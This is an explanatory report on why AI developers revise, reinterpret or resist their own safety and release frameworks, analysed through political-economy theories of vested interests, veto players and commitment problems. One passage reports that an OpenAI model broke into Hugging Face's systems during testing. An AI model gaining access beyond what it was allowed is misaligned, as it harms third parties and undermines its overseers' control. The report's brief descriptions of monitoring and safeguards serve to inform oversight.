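# Why AI developers resist or revise their own safety and release rules

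## What rules have AI developers written for themselves, and who can change them?

A safety framework sets out which abilities would make an AI model dangerous, how the developer tests for them, and what protections must be in place once a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three deal with catastrophic risks, such as weapons that could kill very large numbers of people or AI systems that act against the people running them, rather than everyday harms.

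AI companies wrote these rules, apply them, and can rewrite them, which they often do. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. This report examines what developers do when one of their own rules becomes burdensome, or when outsiders press for a different one, and why.

Some laws now apply alongside developers' voluntary documents. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for handling the most serious risks. According to the newer document, the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and only the newer one depends on statutory thresholds of computing power.

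### One model, from test to decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model, Heron, that is very good at writing software, and that the developer's framework works roughly like OpenAI's.

Staff begin with a capability test of whether Heron can break into well-defended computer systems. They have to try hard to get it to succeed, because a model can score higher if it reasons in writing before it answers or if testers keep the best of many attempts. A team that skips such steps may mistake a capable model for a harmless one. Anthropic (2026) admits in its running log of policy changes that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques of this sort.

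The staff then compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which stronger requirements begin. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may continue developing a High model but may not deploy it until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes Critical in cybersecurity as the ability, given the right tools, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In that September 2026 document, OpenAI announced that Astra, a real model, had become the first to reach this level. In our example, Heron reaches High.

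Some safeguards protect against misuse. The developer vets customers, runs smaller models that screen questions and answers, and fixes the screening when somebody finds a way round it. Other safeguards protect against theft of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or against misbehaviour by Heron itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. These are sealed-off computing environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use the model, and protection against both misuse and misbehaviour once customers do.

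Heron's team next writes one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk, and advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The leadership then decides, and it may reject the advice. So if the chief executive releases Heron after the group advises waiting, he is using a power that the framework gives him. The framework's limit also depends on the leadership's judgment, because the leadership has the final say on what counts as "sufficiently".

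Anthropic's process has moved away from this model. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer attaches a fixed list of controls to each future level of ability, and instead describes the argument a developer should be able to make for its system's safety. It also separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the July 2026 edition, staff draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' systems create much of the risk anyway.

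### Rules of conduct and rules for changing rules

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished primary rules from secondary ones. Primary rules require some actions, such as paying taxes, and forbid others, such as stealing. Secondary rules govern the primary rules by establishing which are valid, who may change them and how, and who decides whether someone has broken one. Hart thought that only a small, close-knit community in a stable setting could manage with primary rules alone, because other communities need a way to resolve doubts about the rules and replace outdated ones.

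A safety framework contains both sorts of rule. "Do not deploy Heron until its risks are sufficiently minimised" is a primary rule that sets a limit. Other provisions assign authority to judge Heron's safeguards, waive a requirement or settle unclear wording. The amendment rule sets the procedure for changing the text itself. These distinctions matter because a developer can pair a very strict limit with a very easy amendment rule, so that the limit lasts roughly as long as the people who can amend it are determined to keep it.

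Hart's analogy is imperfect because a legislature mostly makes rules that bind other people as well as its own members, while a developer's rules bind only the developer, which can release itself from them without outside consent. This creates a commitment problem, since a developer's promise is hard to believe if the developer will later gain by breaking it.

The table below uses the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's rules and the second version of OpenAI's framework. At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as recommendations about deployment. The Google DeepMind row uses the February 2025 edition of its framework, in which the company expected substantial revisions but set no procedure for approving them.

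| Developer | Who puts a change forward | Who approves it | Who else reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board consults |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, by recommendation | OpenAI's leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
| Google DeepMind | No named office | No named body | AGI Safety Council, which periodically reviews how staff carry out the framework |

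Four of these bodies will come up repeatedly:

- Anthropic's board of directors has the final vote on the text of the policy.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who, as Anthropic (2026) put it when it announced Ben Bernanke's appointment, hold no equity in the company.
- OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, and it advises.
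- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the board that oversees what the leadership decides.

The Trust cannot veto a change to the policy, but it can appoint a majority of the directors who vote on that change, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It can also remove them, according to the account of Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. These powers are large but imprecise, and how far they restrain founders and managers in practice is a separate question. The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes amendments, approves release decisions and makes the "judgment calls" on what the policy means, jobs that a legal system would normally divide among several institutions.

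### Four responses to pressure

A developer under pressure to change a rule can refuse. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a list that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew up in October 2026 in reply to a critic. It lists stands that hurt the company, including its clash with the US Department of War, in which it refused to drop restrictions on military uses of Claude. Those restrictions came from Anthropic's terms of use rather than its safety framework, but they too are rules it refused to change under pressure. The blogger agrees that the stands hurt Anthropic a good deal, though he thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

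An AI developer can amend the text of its own rules. In May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that its standard for protecting advanced models from theft no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee determined to steal a model. Until then, the footnote had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

Developers can change what a rule requires in practice by reinterpreting it, without changing its wording. Anthropic's 2023 policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. The company later replaced them with tasks it considered better but did not update the policy, though it concedes that the old wording could be read as requiring an update.

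A developer can also fail to apply its own rule. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It judged the risk minimal, which seems fair for three days. It then extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed tests.

Some of these responses are much easier for outsiders to see than others. Anthropic publishes its amendments, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report. The public knows about the swapped tasks and the late tests because the company disclosed them. Changes among the staff who apply a framework are even harder to see from outside. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and maintains that the team remains.

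A revision can strengthen a rule, weaken it, or do some of each. Between February and July 2026, Anthropic gave the Trust the power to approve its outside reviewers, where before it had only promised to consult the Trust. Over the same months, the company narrowed the audience for unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to "at least 200" employees, with lightly redacted copies for the rest. Resistance can also be good or bad, since a manager can resist by blocking a stricter test or by refusing to drop a sound limit that a customer wants gone.

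### Four explanations

Developers usually explain their revisions as learning from experience. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that its upcoming revision drew on a year of real-world testing, expert feedback and new research. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its policy, it cited more than two years of lessons about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. If learning drives revisions, each should follow an identifiable discovery, such as an incident or a failed procedure. The discovery should determine whether the rules become stricter or looser, and the new wording should fix the specific defect.

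OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 fits that pattern fairly well. During testing, one of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI then tightened the isolation of such workloads and announced that it would revise its framework.

If competition drives the revisions, they should come when rivals release strong models or when a developer fears falling behind. They should mostly loosen the rules, though a developer could also tighten its rules to match a careful rival. The text should also mention competitors, and it does. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic gave a related reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible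 Scaling Policy (RSP), saying that if one developer paused while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting on a forecast. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, worries in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that other companies will treat Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, even though it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

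A third possibility is that the people who hold authority are protecting an arrangement that may give them money, standing or freedom to decide. In that case, revisions should arrive when a rule is about to bind those people. Limits on management should loosen, while the provisions on who decides should stay the same or move further in management's favour. There should also be more duties to publish, which ask fairly little of management, and few outside vetoes. Consistent with this, Anthropic rewrote most of its limits in February 2026 and has kept the same amendment rule since. The Trust's new power over outside reviewers, granted that April, is some evidence against it.

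Inertia can keep a framework unchanged even if no one gains from keeping it. Revising it takes work and agreement across departments, so organisations put it off. If inertia is the explanation, revisions should be rare, cluster after a shock or a deadline, and follow no steady direction, and old provisions should survive even where they serve nobody. Much of OpenAI's framework still dated from 2023 when the company began rewriting it, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. But Anthropic's five editions in the first seven months of 2026 are hard to explain by inertia.

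These explanations can all be partly true of the same revision, and timing alone often won't distinguish them. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's April 2025 update came shortly after reports that the company had sharply shortened its safety reviews. OpenAI may have been in a hurry, or its automated tests may have made long reviews unnecessary, which was roughly its own account. Stated reasons are limited evidence, because any developer can say it learned something. A burdensome tightening that no rival has matched is better evidence of learning. A loosening just before a model would have reached the limit points to competition or self-interest. Attitudes to regulation can help distinguish those two motives, since a developer that loosens only because of its rivals should welcome a law that binds them all equally, while managers protecting their own authority should dislike losing the decision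 to lawmakers.

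## Why do people who benefit from a rule block its reform?

Many people besides executives dislike giving up control over decisions. Landowners, party leaders and school officials have all defended rules that favoured them. Most of what scholars know about this comes from studies of governments rather than firms.

In *Vested Interests and Political Institutions*, the political scientist Terry Moe (2015) argues that every institution gives some people a strong reason to protect it, because they draw a salary from it, win contracts through it or hold an office it created. Moe complains that political scientists constantly use the phrase "vested interests" but leave the idea out of their theories. In an earlier article, *Power and Political Institutions*, he objected that his colleagues treat institutions mainly as ways to cooperate and neglect how far they are also structures of power.

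Moe's later case study, *The Politics of Institutional Reform* (2019), follows the public schools of New Orleans before and after Hurricane Katrina. Until 2005, the people who ran and staffed the schools could block most attempts to change them. The storm scattered these people and they lost that power. The state then turned most of the schools into charter schools, which the local school board does not control. This fits Moe's theory well, although a city that had to rebuild its schools might have changed them a lot anyway.

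Vested interests are a weak explanation for blocked reform because they can explain almost anything. The Moscow Times' *Trying to Tame the Tyranny of Political Economy* recalls a time when economists could cite them to explain closed industries, trade barriers, stagnation and financial crises. A useful theory has to predict which beneficiaries will resist a reform, and when.

### Losing money and losing power

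The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson begin *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000) with railways. In 1850 the United States had 14,518 kilometres of track and Britain had 9,797, while the Russian empire had 501 and the Habsburg empire 1,357. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that the two empires had so little track because people who stood to lose income from railways kept them out. People who lose only money often fail to stop a change, as the Luddites failed to stop mechanised weaving. And a group powerful enough to ban an invention could usually do better by allowing it and taxing the profits.

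That second option disappears if the invention also costs the group its power to tax. In their model, a monopolist controls the government and makes goods with an old technology, while a rival has a better one. The monopolist can pay to keep the rival out, and does so when

(q − s)R + M − sX > C

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power if it blocks the new technology, and s is its chance if it doesn't. R is what it collects from citizens by holding power, M is its profit from the old technology, X is the tax it could collect from the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

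Suppose R is 100, M is 20, X is 30 and C is 5. If the monopolist is certain to stay in power whether or not it blocks the rival, the left side is 20 − 30, or −10, so it lets the rival in and gets richer. Now suppose its chance of staying in power is 90 per cent if it blocks and 60 per cent if it doesn't. The left side becomes 30 + 20 − 18, or 32, so it blocks. The technology is just as good as before, and the monopolist would still earn more from taxing it than from its old business if it were sure of keeping office.

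Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers block new technology when they hold a fair amount of power but worry about losing it. Rulers who face fierce political competition accept new technology because citizens will replace them if they don't, and completely secure rulers accept it because it can't hurt them. Rulers are more likely to block it when office is worth more to them, and less likely when a foreign enemy might exploit their country's backwardness.

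The evidence is a comparison of European countries. On an index that sets British industrial output per head in 1900 at 100, Germany rose from 8 in 1800 to 85 in 1913, while Russia rose from 6 to 20 and Austria-Hungary from 7 to 32. Landowners dominated politics in all of these countries at the start, and industry threatened their rents, but Acemoglu and Robinson argue that only the Russian and Austro-Hungarian elites feared losing power.

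This is a small comparison, and in 2000 Acemoglu and Robinson called their explanation of the difference speculative. The argument can also become circular if the only evidence that an elite felt secure is that it allowed industry. They do offer separate signs of security. The House of Lords protected British landowners until the Liberal government after 1906, and German landowners won tariffs through an alliance with industrialists. Still, anyone who applies the theory elsewhere needs evidence of what the people in power feared that is independent of what they did.

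### A reform that most people would like afterwards

Voters sometimes reject a reform that would leave most of them better off, even though none of them holds any power worth protecting. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed how uncertainty can produce this result.

Suppose 100 people vote on a reform. Forty know that they will gain 2 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 2 and 40 will lose 2, but none of the 60 knows which group they are in. Each of them therefore expects

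(20 × 2 − 40 × 2) / 60 = −0.67

and votes no. The reform fails by 60 votes to 40. Had it passed, 60 people would have gained and 40 would have lost, for a total gain of 40. Everybody in the example is rational and nobody is especially afraid of risk. They could all know these totals and still vote the same way.

Uncertainty can also help pass a reform that leaves most voters worse off. In Fernandez and Rodrik's second example, rescaled to 100 voters, ten people are sure to gain 3. Among the other 90, 20 will gain 3 and 70 will lose 0.67, but nobody knows in advance who will be in which group. All 100 vote for the reform because each of the 90 expects an average gain of about 0.15.

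However, voters are more likely to correct the first mistake than the second. After the bad reform passes, the 70 losers find out who they are and can repeal it at the next vote. After the good reform fails, nobody learns who would have gained from it, so the same people vote it down again. Over time, the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that keep the existing rule in place.

The winners could offer to compensate the losers. In the first example, the 60 winners gain 120 in total and the 40 losers lose 80, so each winner could pay 1.33 to cover the losses and still keep 0.67. But once the reform is in place, the winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying. A voter who foresees this will discount the offer.

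Fernandez and Rodrik had trade policy in mind. Authoritarian governments opened Taiwan and South Korea to trade in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. Business opposed the change in each case and later became its firmest defender. This pattern would fit if firms had been unsure beforehand who would win. A later comment on the paper, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), argues that a reform gives people a reason to move into the activities it rewards. Those who move will then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it with full knowledge at the start. So business support afterwards doesn't prove that the original opposition was a mistake, because the reform may have created its own vested interests.

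### Rules that people have built around

A rule can also last because it has become hard to change. In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), Pierson borrows from economics the idea of increasing returns, where each step along a path makes continuing more attractive than switching to another.

He illustrates this with an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the chance of drawing red next rises to two in three, and after a second red it rises to three in four. After hundreds of draws, one more ball hardly changes the mix, so the proportions settle at a level that depends on luck in the first few draws. A rule can become permanent in a similar way, even if it was never the best one available.

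Four features tend to produce this effect, and a tax code has all of them. It costs a lot to set up, accountants get better at using it, businesses write contracts that assume it, and people make plans expecting it to stay. Pierson thinks the effect is stronger in politics than in markets, because a bad product loses customers to a better one, while a government department seldom has a competitor. Politicians also bear the burden of a reform now and leave the benefit to a successor. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, dismissed a proposal to fix the American pension system's long-term finances because he saw no reason to spend political capital on somebody else's problem in 2010.

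Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations, which Pierson cites, suggests how long organisations can last. She found 58 that had at some point enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, and ten were still above it when she counted. The figures don't explain why these associations lasted. One may survive because its members have invested in it, because its officers protect their jobs, or because people still like going.

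If increasing returns are at work, no one may be to blame for blocking reform. People who would have preferred another rule at the outset may now reasonably want to keep the one they have. This makes path dependence hard to distinguish from self-interest, particularly because, as Pierson notes, authority can also reinforce itself when the people who hold it write rules that give them more.

### How many people have to agree

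Even a widely disliked rule will survive if changing it takes the consent of someone who prefers it. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, uses the term "veto player" for a person or body whose agreement is needed for change. A president, a legislative chamber or a party in a coalition may be one. A single-party government usually has only one veto player. Change becomes harder as veto players grow in number, as their views move apart, and as the members of each become more united.

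In a simple example, a rule can take any value from 0 to 10 and now stands at 1. One veto player wants it at 3 and another wants it at 7. Both will accept an increase to as much as 5, since the first player finds 5 exactly as good as 1 and anything between them better. A third veto player who wants 1.5 would lower that limit to 2. But the limit would not change if the third player wanted 5, because someone whose preference lies between those of the other two will accept any move that they both accept.

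The number of approvals a decision requires can be misleading, because three approvers who think alike may restrain it no more than one would. Vetoes also protect good and bad rules equally, so a country with many of them will find it hard both to adopt a sensible limit and to repeal one.

### Parties that choose how votes become seats

Electoral systems are a good test because the parties that won under the old rules usually decide whether to keep them. Plurality voting gives a district's seat to the candidate with the most votes, while proportional representation gives each party a share of seats that roughly matches its share of votes.

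In *Setting the Rules of the Game* (1999), Carles Boix asked why some countries switched to proportional representation in the early twentieth century and others did not. Workers were gaining the vote and socialist parties were growing. Suppose the socialists have 40 per cent of the vote in a typical district, and liberals and conservatives have 30 per cent each. The socialists could win almost every seat under plurality voting, while a proportional system would give the two older parties about 60 per cent of the seats between them. But if one older party clearly dominates the other, voters who fear socialism can all vote for it, and that party has no reason to change the system.

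Boix tested this on roughly two dozen democracies between the world wars. He measured the share of the vote a party needed to win representation, and compared it with socialist strength combined with the fragmentation of the older parties. As he predicted, the share needed was lower where a strong socialist party faced divided opponents. His account also fits Sweden and Belgium, where the older parties were divided and switched electoral rules, and Britain, where the Conservatives became dominant and the rules stayed in place.

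Later researchers disputed the result. Josephine Andrews and Robert Jackman (2005) found that it depended a good deal on measurement, and argued that politicians of the time were too uncertain about future elections to choose rules so strategically. Thomas Cusack, Torben Iversen and David Soskice (2007) proposed that proportional systems arose where employers and workers already coordinated closely in the economy. Marcus Kreuzer (2010) checked the historical coding behind both accounts and found more support for Boix's. Because there were so few countries to compare, Lucas Leemann and Isabela Mares (2014) studied individual members of the German parliament before the First World War. They found that members' support for proportional representation depended on competition in their own districts and the seats their party could expect to gain.

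These studies make it fairly likely that parties were thinking of their own seats, though their forecasts were poor. They also show that willingness to change a rule is weak evidence of motive. In Boix's account, the older parties gave up a rule that had served them for decades because they wanted to stay in office.

### Managers behind their charters

Company law provides evidence closer to an AI developer. In *What Matters in Corporate Governance?* (2009), the law and finance scholars Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell studied provisions that protect managers from shareholders. They took 24 provisions that a research service had tracked at American companies and picked out six that they expected to matter most:

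- staggered boards, under which shareholders elect only some of the directors each year
- limits on shareholders' power to amend the bylaws
- a supermajority requirement for mergers
- a supermajority requirement for changes to the charter
- poison pills, which dilute the stake of a hostile buyer
- golden parachutes, which pay executives if they lose their jobs after a takeover

A company scores one point on the entrenchment index for each of six provisions it has. Two of them, the limits on amending the bylaws and the supermajority requirement for charter changes, are amendment rules in the sense used for safety frameworks.

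The sample covered 1990 to 2003, with about 1,400 to 1,800 companies in each edition of the data. Companies' market values relative to their assets fell with each step up the index. Investors who bought the least entrenched companies and bet against the most entrenched would have earned about 7 per cent a year beyond what standard models of risk predict. The other 18 provisions had no clear relation to value once the researchers accounted for these six.

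It is much less clear that entrenchment caused the low values. Managers of a struggling company have more reason to fear a takeover, so they may adopt protections because the value is already low. Bebchuk and his colleagues tried to address this by controlling for companies' values at the start of the period, and called their results suggestive. When Kenneth Lehn, Sukesh Patro and Mengxin Zhao (2007) controlled for values in the early 1980s, before most companies had adopted the provisions, the link between entrenchment and low values in the 1990s disappeared. Shane Johnson, Theodore Moorman and Sorin Sorescu (2009) attributed the stock returns largely to differences between industries.

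The effects of staggered boards are also disputed. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe (2017) followed companies over several decades as they adopted or dropped staggered boards. They found no general harm to company value, and some benefit at companies that relied on innovation or on long relationships with customers and suppliers. Protection from shareholders might let managers commit to projects that pay off slowly at some companies, and let them keep jobs they should lose at others.

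The legal procedure matters more than the stock returns in explaining who blocks reform. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders generally can't amend the charter until the board has proposed the amendment, so the directors protected by a staggered board control the first step towards abolishing it. They can still give way. Between 2012 and 2014, around a hundred large companies agreed to end their staggered boards after investors working with a Harvard clinic that Bebchuk directed brought proposals to shareholder votes.

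### Change without repeal

A rule can also change a great deal even if its opponents leave it formally in place. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen describe four ways institutions change.

In displacement, reformers openly replace an old rule with a new one. In layering, they add a new rule beside the old one. A government that can't abolish a state pension, for instance, may add private accounts, and wealthier savers then switch to them and lose interest in defending the state scheme. Drift happens when circumstances change and the rule doesn't, as when inflation reduces the value of a minimum wage fixed in dollars. Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use. Thelen had earlier traced German apprenticeship training to an 1897 law that strengthened craft associations, partly as a counterweight to organised labour. Trade unions later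 became partners in the system and defended it.

Mahoney and Thelen expect the form of change to depend on how strong the defenders' veto is and how much room the rule leaves for interpretation:

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have a strong veto | Layering | Drift |
| Defenders have a weak veto | Displacement | Conversion |

Drift requires little effort from the people who benefit from it. Someone who wants a lower minimum wage, for example, need only prevent an increase and wait for prices to rise. A person who looked only for repeals would miss drift and most conversions.

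The categories describe past changes better than they predict future ones. Readers can also disagree about whether a new paragraph is layering or displacement, depending on whether they consider the whole document or care about the sentence it overrides. Still, the categories correct an assumption in much of the research on persistence, which tends to treat a rule as unchanged as long as its text survives.

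### When beneficiaries reform

People who benefit from a rule do sometimes change it, which is an objection to all of these accounts. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) makes a similar point in its background paper for the 2024 economics prize, which Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson. It observes that institutions persist almost by definition, yet sometimes change within a country. A theory that predicted permanent resistance would be wrong about British landowners, Swedish conservatives and a hundred American boards of directors.

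British landowners let industry grow while they expected to keep their political power. The Russian government changed its policy after defeat in the Crimean War showed that keeping the old economy was also dangerous, because a country without modern industry was open to attack. German landowners could accept industry partly because tariffs protected their income, and their own place in the political system meant they didn't have to rely on others to keep the tariffs. Acemoglu and Robinson add that an educated population makes blocking industry less attractive, since industry then offers more relative to the old arrangement.

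Beneficiaries may also reform a rule when it stops benefiting them, as the parties Boix studied did, or when outsiders can penalize them for refusing, as shareholders did with staggered boards. These cases show that insiders don't always resist reform, but they are weaker evidence against the view that insiders protect their position, because in most of them reform was the safer choice. A clear counterexample would be a group that knowingly gave up secure power for a public benefit and got nothing in return. Such cases may exist, but a historian would have to show that the power was secure and that the group knew it.

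### What would have to be true at an AI company

Most of this research explains why rules last, whereas AI developers change theirs often. Pierson contrasts firms with governments on this point, because a firm's owners can usually reorganise it as they choose. So at a company, it makes more sense to ask which provisions survive even though executives could change almost any of them.

Vested interests can explain resistance to reform only if the people who gain from a provision can also block its amendment. A chief executive may gain nothing from a particular capability threshold and may welcome its removal. He gains more from a clause that lets him judge whether safeguards are sufficient, though how much more depends on who owns and governs the company.

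The theory about fear of losing power also requires that the proposed change threaten executives' authority, not just their money or time. Outside reviewers who can stop a release threaten that authority. If reviewers can only publish an opinion, the executives remain in charge, and resistance would need another explanation, such as secrecy or expense. The losers must also be hard to compensate. Executives are easier to compensate than Russian landowners were, because a firm can promise a departing executive a large payment in a contract that a court will enforce, while nobody could give the landowners a similar guarantee.

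Fernandez and Rodrik's arithmetic applies poorly to decisions inside a company because it depends on voting, and a chief executive can overrule a worried majority of departments. It may apply better to relations between companies. Several developers could all benefit from a common safety rule and still hold back, because none of them knows whose models it would delay most, and they won't find out unless they adopt it.

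A count of veto players has to include everyone whose consent really matters. Anthropic's executives formally need the board's approval to change the text of the policy. But by Tsebelis's reasoning, the board makes change harder only if at least some directors' preferences differ from the executives'.

A rule produces increasing returns only if people have built things around it. Staff may have designed tests for a particular threshold, customers may rely on a particular safeguard, and regulators may expect reports in a particular form. Even an executive with complete authority will then find the rule hard to change. People have probably built little around a threshold for an ability that no model has reached yet, so executives can delete it easily.

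Under Mahoney and Thelen's scheme, if nobody outside management has a strong veto, a developer would be likely to replace a precisely worded rule (displacement) and to reinterpret one that depends on words like "sufficiently" (conversion). But an executive who can amend a rule within weeks has less need to reinterpret it. When a developer reinterprets a rule it could have rewritten, one possible reason is to avoid publicity, since readers may compare a new edition with the last one but not notice a new reading. Another is carelessness. Either could explain why Anthropic failed to update its policy when it replaced the placeholder tests, or it may have honestly believed that the wording already allowed the change.

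## Why do organisations drop limits they set for themselves?

People can set a limit sincerely and still drop it later, even if their values and information stay the same. A promise often brings much of its benefit before anyone has to keep it. Once other people have acted on it, the promiser has less to gain by keeping it.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gave this commitment problem its standard form in economics. In one of its examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for dams or levees there. If people believed the announcement, they would build elsewhere. But they expect the government to protect the houses once they are built, so they build on the flood plain anyway, and the government pays for the levees. Each government decision is the best available at the time, yet the country ends up worse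 off than if a law had banned the houses.

Patents raise the same difficulty. Once a company has invented a drug, a government could help patients by cancelling the patent and letting rivals make cheap copies. But if the government were known for doing this, companies would develop few new drugs.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if officials choose what is best from each moment onwards, taking the past as given. Such a policy ignores how people's earlier choices depended on what they expected officials to do now. Even competent, well-meaning officials who judge the whole future correctly can run into this problem. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it can arise even without conflicting interests, in a society where all households are identical.

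The best-known application is to central banks, and it helped win Kydland and Prescott the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only if prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose unemployment is normally 5 per cent, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. If everyone expects stable prices, the bank can create 4 per cent inflation and cut unemployment to 3 per cent. But people come to expect the 4 per cent and build it into wages. Unemployment then returns to 5 per cent, while inflation stays at 4 per cent. If the bank suddenly stopped prices from rising, unemployment would go up to 7 per cent.

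Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to be simple, so that people could easily see when officials broke them, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that Congress could pass rules that took effect only after two years. An AI developer would struggle to copy that delay, because its staff could end up applying tests designed for much weaker models.

### A promise to pause

Suppose the developer of Heron promises to pause work on its next model if the safeguards are late. The figures are invented, though Anthropic once made a promise of this kind. The developer gains 10 from the promise through trust and easier recruitment. It expects a 30 per cent chance the safeguards will be late. If they are, it would lose 15 by pausing or 6 in reputation by breaking the promise.

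If it plans to keep the promise, it expects to gain

10 − (0.3 × 15) = 10 − 4.5 = 5.5

If it plans to break the promise, it expects to gain

10 − (0.3 × 6) = 10 − 1.8 = 8.2

Making the promise is rational either way, because saying nothing would bring in nothing. Suppose the safeguards are late. The recruits have already joined, so the 10 no longer affects the decision. The developer would lose 15 by pausing and 6 by carrying on, so it carries on. These losses are the same whether or not its executives honestly meant to pause.

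Outsiders can make the same calculation. Suppose they give trust in proportion to how likely they think a pause is, so they give 5 instead of 10 if they see a 50 per cent chance. A developer that will break its word still gains from promising if it receives more than 1.8. It would therefore make the promise even if outsiders saw only a 20 per cent chance of a pause and gave it 2. So companies may keep making promises that few people believe. The reputational loss of 6 would probably shrink as well, since people who never believed a promise have less reason to feel cheated.

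Outsiders can rely on the promise only if the developer would lose more than 15 by breaking it. Damage to its reputation accounts for 6 of that, so the penalty must be more than 9. With a penalty of 10, the developer would lose 16 by breaking the promise, so it pauses when the safeguards are late and never incurs the penalty.

Whether a developer would accept such a penalty depends on how much outsiders already trust it. A developer that accepts the penalty expects to gain 5.5. One that refuses gains only 0.2 if outsiders see a 20 per cent chance of a pause, but 8.2 if they would trust it fully without the penalty. Developers that outsiders already trust therefore have the least reason to accept one.

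Rivals also affect these sums, because much of the cost of pausing is business that they would take:

| Situation | Cost of pausing | Cost of breaking the promise | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added penalty | 15 | 6 | Carries on |
| Added penalty of 10 | 15 | 16 | Pauses |
| Rivals pause too, no added penalty | 5 | 6 | Pauses |
| A rival is about to overtake it, added penalty of 10 | 25 | 16 | Carries on |

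A penalty that deters a developer from dropping its limits when competition is weak can fail when competition is intense. A developer that could count on its rivals to pause might need no penalty. A competitor clause, such as the one OpenAI adopted, makes the role of rivals explicit, but it also makes one company's limit depend on the conduct of the least careful company.

The reputational loss of 6 also deters a developer less as its survival becomes less certain. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that kings who feared for their survival cared little about whether anyone would lend to them later, so they often broke their word in expensive wars. Suppose the loss of 6 is spread over three years, at 2 a year. A developer that thinks it has only an even chance of surviving each year expects to lose 1 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third,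 or 1.75 in all.

Reputation also matters less to someone who no longer needs the people he has let down. North and Weingast mention that Edward I of England seized the wealth of the Jews once Italian merchants began operating on a larger scale. A young AI company may need a reputation for caution to attract researchers. Once it can attract them with high pay or powerful computers, it has less to lose by disappointing those who came for its principles.

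### Who ties whom to the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. The social theorist Jon Elster made this story the standard image of self-binding in a 1979 book. He returned to it two decades later in *Ulysses Revisited*, the opening chapter of another book, which describes how people restrict their own choices. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists.

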